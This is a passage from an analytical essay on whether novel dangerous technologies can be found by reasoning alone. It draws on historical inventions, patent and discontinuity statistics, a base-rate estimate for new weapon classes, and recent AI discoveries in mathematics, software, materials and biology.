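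The bomb was therefore reachable by reasoning only in the weak sense, not the strong one. Scientists needed theory to see that it might be possible, but they discovered the splitting of uranium unexpectedly in the laboratory, and the rest took years of experiment and construction. Even after they had working weapons, they still had to correct their theory from observation, as the Castle Bravo test showed in 1954.

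### "An expert in explosives"

Admiral William Leahy was the senior military adviser to Roosevelt and Truman. In 1945, while the atomic bomb project was still secret, he told Truman, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Nielsen points out that Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy and knew the navy's weapons well, though people often repeat his remark as an example of ignorance.

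In a passage that a university website reproduces alongside the *Testimony of Akira Onogi*, Leahy blamed his error on his long experience with explosives in the navy. Every explosion he had seen was chemical, and nothing in that experience suggested that two inert lumps of metal could destroy a city. Nielsen argues that the idea is absurd until one knows some relativity, some particle physics and how quickly a branching process grows.

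Leahy's remark is only one anecdote, but it is a useful warning for anyone asking experts about novel threats. Specialists in existing weapons are the natural people to consult, yet they may be both the most confident and the least informed about a weapon that works on a different principle. Leahy was more confident than the people who understood the device. Truman recalled, in a passage from his memoirs reprinted in the encyclopedia article *Truman, Harry S*, that the scientists had made many predictions about the first test but that nobody was sure of the outcome. Rutherford made a mistake similar to Leahy's within his own field when he judged atomic energy by the reactions he knew.

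### Public-key cryptography

Cryptographers improved their ciphers for centuries without questioning the need for a shared secret key. In 1969 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, read an old telephone-company report about a way to scramble speech without a shared secret. The person receiving the call added noise to the line and then subtracted it. Ellis proved that written messages could in principle work in a similar way, but he had no practical method. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, found one in 1973, and his colleague Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards.

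GCHQ kept all this secret until 1997. Meanwhile Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, had published the idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. A small example shows how it works:

1. Alice and Bob openly agree on two numbers, 11 and 2.
2. Alice secretly picks 4. She works out 2^4 = 16, divides by 11 and sends Bob the remainder, 5.
3. Bob secretly picks 7. He works out 2^7 = 128, divides by 11 and sends Alice the remainder, which is 7.
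4. Alice raises Bob's number to her secret power. The remainder of 7^4 is 3.
5. Bob raises Alice's number to his secret power. The remainder of 5^7 is also 3.

They now share the number 3, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper has to work out which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 5. That is easy here, since there are only ten possibilities. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to do it quickly on an ordinary computer.

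The arithmetic that the inventors used had been in textbooks since the early nineteenth century, so for about 170 years anyone who thought to look could have found an entirely new kind of secrecy. This is the best real evidence that known theory can contain large, unsuspected possibilities, though it would be stronger if people had been looking. The method is too slow to be of much use without computers, and once computers became common, at least two groups discovered it within seven years. A superintelligence in 1970 would have been only a few years ahead of them.

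Even here, people rely partly on experience. Nobody has proved that the eavesdropper's problem is hard. Users trust the method partly because many skilled people have failed to break it, but a cleverer attacker might succeed.

### Shor's algorithm

In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories in the United States, showed mathematically that a quantum computer could quickly find the factors of very large numbers. Cocks's encryption method, which three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had independently rediscovered in 1977, is secure only if factoring is hard. Shor's algorithm also solves the problem that protects Diffie and Hellman's method.

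Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding the length of a repeating pattern. Dividing successive powers of 2 by 15, for example, leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 and so on, repeating every four. Raising 2 to half that length gives 2^2 = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Mathematicians already knew this method, but for a number with hundreds of digits the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. Shor showed that a quantum computer could find it in a number of steps that grows roughly as the cube of the number of digits, so doubling the length of the key would multiply the work by only about eight.

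No machine could run Shor's algorithm when he published it. The physicist Richard Feynman had proposed quantum computers in the early 1980s, and several theorists had since found problems that a quantum computer could solve faster than an ordinary one. Those problems had little practical use, but each made the next discovery easier, and Shor built directly on one of them. Theorists can advance in small tested steps by using proofs instead of experiments. An invention that people can't reach by small steps of building and testing may therefore be easy to reach through a series of proofs.

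Many physicists doubted the danger was real, because the slightest disturbance spoils a quantum calculation. In 1995 Shor published a method of correcting the resulting errors, which was again purely theoretical but weakened their main objection. Hardware has advanced much more slowly. A team from IBM and Stanford first ran a version of Shor's algorithm in 2001, using it to factor the number 15.

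Theorists have meanwhile reduced the size of machine that an attacker would need. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a widely used key length would take 20 million quantum bits, the basic units of a quantum computer, running for eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million, running for under a week. No existing machine had nearly that many, but theoretical work alone had cut the number required by a factor of 20.

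The algorithm fits the strong sense, and a machine that can use it against real codes fits the weak one. The gap between the two has given defenders time to prepare. In 2024, 30 years after the warning, the US standards agency published replacement methods that resist the known quantum attacks. Those methods can't protect messages that somebody has already copied and is keeping until a suitable machine exists. If the attack had run on ordinary computers, the first person to find it could have used it immediately.

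### Steam, flight and penicillin

Other important inventions owed much less to theory. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and physicists worked out thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, more than a century later. Newcomen's engine turned well under 1 per cent of the energy in its coal into useful work. By the 1830s the best pumping engines in the Cornish mines managed about 10 per cent. Mine owners had their engines' performance published every month, so engineers could see which changes helped. The French engineer Sadi Carnot did not publish the first general theory of such engines until 1824, and few people read it.

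Even so, Newcomen's engine relied on atmospheric pressure, which experimenters had discovered in the previous century. Without that knowledge, it is hard to see why anyone would have tried to get work out of a vacuum.

Wilbur and Orville Wright had a theory and found that its numbers were wrong. Engineers calculated the lift of a wing as

lift = k × area × speed² × C

where C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant that people had to measure. The usual value of k dated from the eighteenth century and was about 50 per cent too high. In 1901 the Wrights' glider produced only about a third of the lift that they had calculated, so they built a small wind tunnel in their bicycle shop and tested up to 200 model wings. Their next glider flew well, and they added an engine in 1903. They had also treated lift, control and power as separate problems, which let them test their choices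 a few at a time. Mathematicians were only beginning to explain how a wing produces lift.

Penicillin began with an accident. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had contaminated one of his dishes in a London hospital and killed the bacteria around it. He could not purify the substance responsible. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford took it up about ten years later. In May 1940 they infected eight mice and treated four, and by the next morning only those four were alive. They treated their first patient in 1941. American researchers then searched through moulds from many places for one that produced more of the drug, found it on a melon, and improved it further by causing random mutations. How penicillin kills bacteria became clear only in the 1960s. (Accidents of this kind can also produce weapons, and the first nerve agents came from commercial research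 on insecticides in the 1930s.)

| Invention | From theory | From accident or observation | Path of small improvements | Idea to working device | Expert foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | That air exerts pressure | Practical experience of pumps and boilers | Yes, for over a century | About 20 years from the first model with a piston | Little |
| Aeroplane | A formula for lift | Wind-tunnel tests and glider flights | Yes, through gliders | About a century from the first modern design, and four years for the Wrights | Divided until the end |
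| Penicillin | Almost nothing | A contaminated dish | Only after the discovery | 12 years from the dish to the first patient | None |
| Fission bomb | The chain reaction and the feasible size | The splitting of uranium | None from chemical explosives, perhaps one from reactors | 12 years from Szilard's idea, and six and a half from fission | Vague for decades, specific for about a year |
| Public-key cryptography | Nearly everything | Nothing new | None from earlier ciphers | About four years | None, since experts thought a shared secret essential |
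| Shor's algorithm | Everything, for the algorithm | A great deal, for the machine | Through earlier quantum algorithms | Seven years to factor 15, with real codes still out of reach | A few theorists |

The dangerous cases depended more on theory than the harmless ones did, but six inventions chosen for contrast can't establish a general rule. The last column is more informative, because it shows no case where most experts expected what happened, and for the right reason, well before it happened, even when the subject was famous and many people were working on it.

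### Why tinkering stalls

In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), the economic historian Joel Mokyr offers an explanation of why theory matters. He distinguishes knowledge of how nature behaves from knowledge of how to do things, which consists of instructions, like a recipe. He calls the knowledge of nature on which a technique rests its epistemic base. This base can be so narrow that people know only that a recipe works, but not why.

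People can use a recipe with a narrow base, but they have trouble improving it. They can't predict which changes will help or adapt the recipe to new conditions, and they waste effort on things a theory would rule out, such as perpetual motion machines. In Mokyr's account, this is why earlier inventions so often brought a burst of progress followed by a long pause. Vaccination is an example. In 1796 Edward Jenner showed that infection with cowpox protects people from smallpox, but he didn't know why, and nobody produced a vaccine against a different disease for more than 80 years. Louis Pasteur and his colleagues, who knew that microbes cause disease and had learned to weaken them, then produced several within a few years.

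Cornish engineers kept improving the steam engine for decades with little theory of how it worked, because they could measure the result of every change. Trial and error stalls soonest where measurement is slow, expensive or dangerous, or where intermediate designs do nothing. The fission bomb is an extreme case because no part of it made sense without nuclear physics.

Mokyr also stresses that knowledge helps only people who can find it and understand it. Noddack published the right suggestion about uranium in 1934, but it had practically no effect. A superintelligence could widen the base of a technique by working out why it works, and could also find published knowledge that people have overlooked. Either might restart progress on techniques that have been stalled for years, including harmful ones. However, Mokyr was explaining economic growth, and his theory provides no estimate of how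 many harmful techniques remain unexplained.

### The cases that nobody tells

Historians and their readers prefer dramatic stories, so famous inventions are a biased sample. Suppose an invention that came from a sudden theoretical insight is five times as likely to become famous as one from patient tinkering. If half of the famous inventions came from theory, only one in six of all inventions would have. The bias also affects details. Wellerstein told Grace that popular accounts of the bomb exaggerate Einstein's part because he was famous and leave out Szilard's wrong ideas, which makes Szilard's foresight look much better than it was.

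People also tend to forget dangers that turned out to be imaginary. In the 1960s Soviet scientists reported a new, syrupy form of water, later called polywater. In 1969 an American physicist warned in *Nature* that it might ruin the planet much as the fictional Ice-9 would. By 1973 researchers had established that polywater was just impure water. Anyone who studies only Szilard will think that lone scientists who warn about new physics are usually right.

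Other omissions bias the record the opposite way. Governments conceal discoveries. GCHQ, for example, kept its work on public-key cryptography secret for more than 20 years, and we know about it only because the agency decided to release the papers. If someone had found a dangerous technology and kept it secret, we would have no case to study.

A danger that nobody has found leaves no record. If chemists had stopped examining uranium in 1937, the only record would be a generation of failed predictions about atomic energy, and a careful historian might have cited them as a reason to ignore the next prediction.

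## Counts across many inventions

Patent records include dull inventions as well as famous ones, so they are a less biased sample than the cases historians choose to write about. Researchers have used patents to test whether theory helps most when the parts of a design depend heavily on one another. The NK model and the forty-choice device both suggest that it does, but neither is evidence about real inventors.

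### Patents and interdependent parts

Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, treated invention as a search for useful combinations of components. Their sample was about 17,000 patents that the United States granted in 1990. Patent examiners sort inventions into narrow subclasses, and Fleming and Sorenson treated each subclass as a component. They then used the record of earlier patents to estimate how strongly the components interact. *Industries’ Potential for Interdependency and Profitability*, a later paper that borrows their measure, gives the two steps:

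1. For each subclass, divide the number of different subclasses that inventors have combined with it by the number of patents that use it. The result is its ease of recombination.
2. For each patent, invert the scores of its subclasses and average them. A high result means that the components are hard to combine with others.

Suppose 100 patents use a type of screw and together combine it with 80 other components. The screw's ease of recombination is 0.8, and the inverse is 1.25. If 100 patents use a certain coating, but always with the same five components, its ease of recombination is 0.05, and the inverse is 20. The screw evidently works with almost anything, while the coating probably needs those five components.

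The measure is noisy. A sample of patent holders estimated how much changing one part of their invention would require them to change the rest. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the scores, so the scores account for about 9 per cent of the variation in the answers. Some components may also appear together out of habit.

Fleming and Sorenson judged how useful each invention was by counting the later patents that cited it. They found that drawing on scientific research helped most when an invention's components were strongly interdependent. This agrees with the forty-choice calculation.

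Science can help an inventor without supplying the design. *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*, by Fleming and Sorenson in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a company trying to make a damper from fluids that thicken in an electric field. One of its engineers calculated that even the best possible version would be impractical, so the company switched to fluids that respond to magnetism and built successful shock absorbers. In another case, a theory of how brain cells absorb serotonin led a chemist at the drug company Eli Lilly to keep working on compounds that had already failed, and he eventually found Prozac. An AI that could identify which approaches were hopeless and which failures were worth another try could help someone looking for a harmful technology in the same ways.

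The article also reports that inventors who use science to combine interdependent parts produce inventions that are, on average, about twice as important as those of inventors who rearrange independent parts. But the two groups differ in the kind of parts they work with as well as in their use of science, so we can't credit the whole difference to science.

Krieger, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2024), in *Standing on the shoulders of science*, made a narrower comparison using 1.2 million US patents. They estimated each patent's value from the movement in its owner's share price when the patent came out. Within the same company, patents that directly cited scientific articles were worth 5 to 18 per cent more than the others. They also contained more unusual combinations of words, which suggests that science leads inventors further from what already exists. These average advantages are modest,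 and Krieger and colleagues did not test whether they grow with interdependence.

*The dual frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) traced citations across 4.8 million patents and found that most patents connect to a scientific article. About a fifth cited science directly. Another 53 per cent were two or three steps away, meaning that they cited a patent that cited science, or were one step further removed. Most inventors therefore work at some distance from current research, but few work in complete isolation from it.

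### What citations leave out

A patent can be cited often because it is useful, fashionable or broad, none of which has much to do with danger. Share prices are no better a measure, since they reflect the profit investors expect. A cheap method of mass poisoning would have no legal market and might never be patented, and secret military inventions may also be missing from patent records.

Citations are an imperfect record even of how inventors work. American law requires applicants to list documents that bear on whether their invention deserves a patent, but not a paper that persuaded them to abandon a bad idea. A citation count can therefore miss help like the engineer's calculation about electric fluids, so the patents may understate the value of theory. They may also overstate it, because patents mostly record searches that succeeded, and nobody knows how many inventors followed a theory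 for years and found nothing.

The patent studies also give no estimate of how many of the designs that need theory are dangerous.

### Sudden jumps

If a technology has no path of small improvements, we might expect its arrival to show up as a sudden jump in some measure of performance. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies how AI may develop, has collected jumps of this kind and measures them in years of earlier progress:

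size of jump = (new value − value expected from the trend) / usual progress per year

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, and the highest temperature at which any known material did this had been rising by about 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 researchers found a material that beat the trend by roughly 57 degrees, which equals about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate (57 divided by 0.41). For a trend that grows exponentially, the same calculation uses logarithms.

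*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. Ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once in at least one trend. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained such a jump. Another 53 events produced jumps that were smaller or hard to distinguish from an irregular trend. Because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps, they treat their results as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. Grace also warns that some of the data are unreliable, though she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the clear events.

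Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from roughly half as effective as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as effective, which is two doublings. One of the bombs of 1945 was about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. That is another 11 doublings, or some 5,600 years of progress at the old pace. AI Impacts used fuller data and put the jump at around 7,000 years. If we assume instead that the old progress was linear, the same rough figures give three million years. The jump is enormous under either assumption, but the exact number of years means little because it depends so heavily on which one we choose.

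It is much less clear that nuclear weapons made explosions cheaper. AI Impacts found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness, although the evidence is weak. A nuclear weapon's high energy per kilogram lets a bomber carry it, but cost matters more to how many people could make one. A recipe for ruin would have to be cheap as well as powerful. In the AI Impacts data, 11 of the 16 trends for individual features of a product, such as the size of a ship, had a jump of more than a century, but none of the six trends for a product's main performance did. That is mildly reassuring, but six trends are very few.

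A big jump also doesn't mean that an invention was reachable only by reasoning. The first aeroplanes to cross the Atlantic non-stop, in 1919, were about four times as fast as the best liners. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The first intercontinental missiles made a similar leap, and Grace thinks anyone who had watched the trend in rocket speed could have predicted it. The Great Eastern, a ship launched in 1858, was perhaps 400 years ahead of its time, mainly because its designer wanted to build something huge.

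Of the ten events, only nuclear weapons and the superconductor closely followed a change in basic physics, and theory played very different roles in the two. Physicists had believed that theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin, and experimenters proved them wrong. Theory guided physicists toward the bomb after fission was discovered. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* attributes the size of the nuclear jump to a gap in nature between the energy scales of chemical and nuclear reactions. Nobody knows how many other such gaps exist.

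Jumps may also come in groups. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After 1987, for example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for harmful technologies, the first version of a new weapon could be a poor guide to what follows within a few years, and defences built against that version might not last.

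On average, each trend had a jump of more than a century about once every thousand years. At that rate, there would be a jump roughly every 26 years across 38 trends, or every two or three years across 380. Since nobody has a complete list of the trends that matter for mass harm, we can't turn this per-trend rate into a rate for dangerous inventions.

### Several inventors at once

Hewlett-Packard developed its inkjet printer after IBM, Xerox and others had spent millions of dollars on the idea without making it reliable. An engineer at Canon invented the same thing independently. Coincidences like this are common. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. They argued that inventions become more or less inevitable once a society has the necessary knowledge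 and a use for them.

Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961 and argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He argued that many discoveries have only one name attached because the other researchers stopped when they heard the news. If he was right, suppressing a dangerous discovery usually delays it rather than preventing it. A superintelligence would also mostly speed up discoveries that people would have made anyway, so it would add less danger over a long period.

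But the lists can't establish that discoveries are inevitable. Of the 264 multiple discoveries Merton studied, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price pointed out that chance would produce similar numbers. Suppose 1,000 discoveries are ready to be made, and researchers make 1,000 successful attempts, each landing on one of them at random. We should expect about 184 discoveries to have two discoverers, 61 to have three, and 368 to have none. So researchers could make many multiple discoveries and still miss more than a third of the discoveries within their reach.

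Other problems make the lists look more impressive than they are. Researchers who read the same journals are not fully independent, and two inventions may look the same only because somebody has described them loosely. An invention can also come long after its components are ready, as public-key cryptography did. The lists also contain only things that people managed to find, which is the most serious problem when estimating novel threats.

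### A base rate for new kinds of weapon

We can start an estimate from a base rate without knowing what the next invention will be. The calculation below, which is only an illustration, counts chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as three new classes of weapon that appeared in the 125 years from 1900 to 2025.

A Poisson model assumes that events occur independently and at a constant average rate. To estimate that rate from so few events, statisticians often begin with the Jeffreys prior, a standard assumption for when they know very little in advance. Here it has the effect of adding half an event to the count:

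rate = (3 + 0.5) / 125 = 0.028 a year

chance of at least one new class in ten years = 1 − e^(−0.028 × 10) ≈ 24 per cent

The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a new class. Someone who thinks poison or deliberate infection is too old to be a twentieth-century invention might accept only two. In 1948 a United Nations commission listed four kinds of weapon of mass destruction, because it counted weapons that scatter radioactive material separately from atomic explosives. Adding hydrogen bombs and cyberweapons would make six.

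| New classes counted since 1900 | Rate per year | Chance of another in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 18 per cent |
| 3 | 0.028 | 24 per cent |
| 4 | 0.036 | 30 per cent |
| 5 | 0.044 | 36 per cent |
| 6 | 0.052 | 41 per cent |

Even if everyone agreed on a count of three, the rate would be very uncertain because there are so few events. Its 90 per cent range is about 0.009 to 0.056 a year, or an 8 to 43 per cent chance of at least one event in ten years.

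The estimate also depends on the starting date. Counting three classes since 1800 would give a ten-year chance of only 14 per cent. All three classes in the main count had appeared by 1945, and if the rate had stayed at 0.028 a year, the chance of 80 years without another would have been about 11 per cent. The gap could be luck, but the rate may also have fallen. Counting only the years since 1945 would give a ten-year chance of about 6 per cent. There are also reasons to expect a higher rate, because the world has far more scientists than in 1900 and AI may add to their efforts.

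None of the three new classes of weapon has caused devastation on the scale that Bostrom describes. Chemical weapons, for example, killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, a small fraction of those who died in it. To get from the base rate of new classes to a risk of catastrophe, we would need the chance that a new weapon is destructive enough, that somebody uses it, and that defences fail. Three cases are too few to estimate any of these well.

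Past weapons may also be the wrong things to count. Governments developed all three classes in large programmes, so their history may be a poor guide to what a small group could make with an AI's help. A count of weapons leaves out accidental harm. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, came into use around 1930 as safe gases for refrigerators, and chemists did not warn until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Including cases like this would raise the rate, but there is no agreed list of them.

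## What AI systems have discovered so far

Those counts all describe human inventors. AI systems have now made discoveries too, and these are more direct evidence of what a more capable system might find. Nearly all the published ones are harmless, so they bear on novel threats only indirectly. How much each one tells us depends on how the system, or the people using it, found out whether an answer was right. There are four main kinds of feedback:

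1. Proof checking. A program confirms every step of a mathematical argument.
2. Fast automatic scoring. A program runs each candidate, such as a piece of software, and measures how well it does.
3. Simulation. A computer model predicts how a candidate would behave in the real world, and may be wrong.
4. Physical experiment. Somebody makes the thing and tests it.

Fast feedback lets search make up for weak reasoning. If 1 per cent of a system's attempts succeed, 500 attempts give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. When a program can check each attempt in seconds, people need to look only at the ones that pass. A laboratory that needs a week for each check would take almost ten years to test all 500. To tell whether a result came from reasoning or search, we need to know how many attempts failed, which developers often don't publish.

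### Mathematics with a proof checker

Mathematicians traditionally check a proof by reading it. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so an AI can discard a faulty argument and try another without waiting for a person.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a test of whether AI models can solve open mathematical problems. At Epoch AI's request, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 problems he considered both important and difficult from the 652 unsolved ones in his catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that the proof-checking program Lean accepted. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models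 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and the number of problems it had solved rose to five. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but failed in all 172 attempts at the problems it never solved. Success therefore seems to have depended more on the problem than on luck. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384. But because nobody knew beforehand which problems Astra could solve, all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 per solved problem. Someone searching for a dangerous technology would also have to pay for failed attempts.

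The test may understate Astra's ability to find arguments, because writing a proof in Lean can be a large project in itself. An earlier OpenAI result on an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in one release by OpenAI.

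### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of results. *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, in the Indian Express, reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful public service. If each group answers one of those problems, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent of them. If each failure took as much computing as the average result, the total was equivalent to about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per success.

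OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single agent answering a single prompt, which is a modest amount of search for problems that had defeated specialists. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

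Many of the results also remain unverified. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the solved problems, about a third, came with Lean code at release. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and the other two depended on it, and revised 14 others. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

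By late November about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expected most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but some to contain serious errors. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can tell whether the 9 per cent were the easiest problems on the list or a fair sample.

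OpenAI used far more search a month earlier on a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. More than 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and exchanged nearly three million messages, according to *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026). They produced about 130 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model writes. It is also unclear how much they found unaided. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

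### Old ideas and the Riemann hypothesis

One of the October manuscripts proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. Human experts have since worked through the argument. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one needed none, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

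Many people had looked for a way to approach the Riemann hypothesis, whereas hardly anyone had been looking for public-key cryptography before its inventors found it. The October proof is therefore stronger evidence than public-key cryptography that human experts can miss important consequences of what they already know. It is also evidence that an AI can find them. This evidence is limited to mathematics, where a proof needs no new observations.

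On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The next day the organizations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof after running several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish the code proves the statement but don't explain why the statement is true. If an AI designed a technology in the same way, people might not understand the design until long after they learned that it worked.

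Levent Alpöge and Claude produced the full proof together. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a letter in which Alpöge wrote that he had set out to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and had guided Claude to the right comparison. He wrote that Claude then went far ahead of him. Alpöge's account is the only one of who did what, and he works for the company that makes Claude. The work took months of expert guidance, so it doesn't show that Claude could have done it alone.

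The result also came sooner than forecasters expected. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, had estimated a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the prize problems by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

In all these cases the question came before the answer, which would not be true of a novel threat. Several mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model had come up with some of the October problems itself, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model can find worthwhile questions as well as answers, which would matter more for novel threats than another hard proof.

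### What a program can score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves computer programs by trial and error. A language model suggests changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the system builds on the best. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

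AlphaEvolve combines reasoning with search. Its language model suggests better changes than random mutation would. But the system would still do badly on a problem like the forty-choice device, where partial success earns no score, unless the language model could work out most of the choices on its own.

AI systems have also found many previously unknown flaws in software, which a tester can often confirm by running the program and seeing it fail. In the final of a US government competition in 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and 18 real ones. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, and in April that a newer model had found thousands. Most such totals come from the companies that sell the models, and they are not all counts of the same thing.

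A total count of flaws also doesn't separate new examples of a familiar kind from a new kind. However many examples an AI finds, a familiar kind is a known threat that people already have routines for fixing. Weaknesses in cryptography can be more serious because many systems may depend on the same method. The software developer Willison (2026) mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on having Claude look for such weaknesses and found some. A small company or a criminal group could afford that. In this field, a dangerous discovery gets much the same feedback as a harmless one, and the people who maintain the software can use the same search to find and repair flaws first.

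### Simulation without the laboratory

Simulations can screen far more candidates than anyone could build, but a candidate that passes is still only a prediction. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that GNoME, a system trained on simulated materials, had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them likely to be stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals, but most of the predictions remain untested. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri later examined some of them and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

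A well-known 2022 demonstration has the same limitation. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, tested whether their drug-discovery software could be misused by having it propose toxic molecules instead of medicines. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 that it predicted would be highly toxic. Some were existing chemical weapons that had not been in its training data, and others appeared to be new. The researchers made none of them, so nobody knows how many of the predictions were right or how many of the molecules could be made.

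The software searched for a kind of harm that chemists already understood, so the demonstration is good evidence that AI can suggest new members of a known class of weapon, but much weaker evidence that it can find a new class. It does show that the person asking needs to specify only an effect and doesn't have to know what the answer will look like.

### Designs that people made and tested

Biologists have begun to get working designs from AI after few experiments. In 2025 Chai Discovery reported testing up to 20 AI-designed antibodies against each of 52 targets. About 16 per cent of the antibodies attached to their target, and half of the targets had at least one success. Earlier methods typically succeeded about once in a thousand tests. If each design has an independent chance of working, a laboratory now needs about six tests on average to find one that attaches, compared with 1,000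 before. These are the company's own figures, and an antibody that attaches to its target is still far from being a medicine.

The same year, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write whole genomes, rather than single proteins, for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs and got 16 working viruses. The designs were based on a natural virus that biologists have studied for decades, and the researchers kept viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the training data. The AI had learned enough from recorded genomes to make many changes at once without breaking the virus, which gradual evolution might have found difficult. It did not invent a new form of life, and the researchers still had to test the designs in the laboratory to see which worked.

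In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders could miss some dangerous proteins after AI had redesigned them. The team worked with suppliers to close most of the gap before publishing. The original proteins were known hazards, but the software had not been built to catch the redesigned versions, so these come closer to novel threats than anything AI has discovered in mathematics.

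It can be hard to tell how much an AI contributed to a result, even when an experiment confirms it. In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people without AI might have announced the discovery soon afterwards, and AI would have only saved some time. To settle this, we would need to know what the Copenhagen group had told Claude and what Claude worked out for itself.

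Experimental results can also be misinterpreted. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that it had made none, mainly because the analysis had misidentified known materials as new.

Open-ended research has no automatic check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. A run with a different model on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that these agents could build and run experiments without reaching conclusions that experts would accept.

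### Asking a model to rediscover the past

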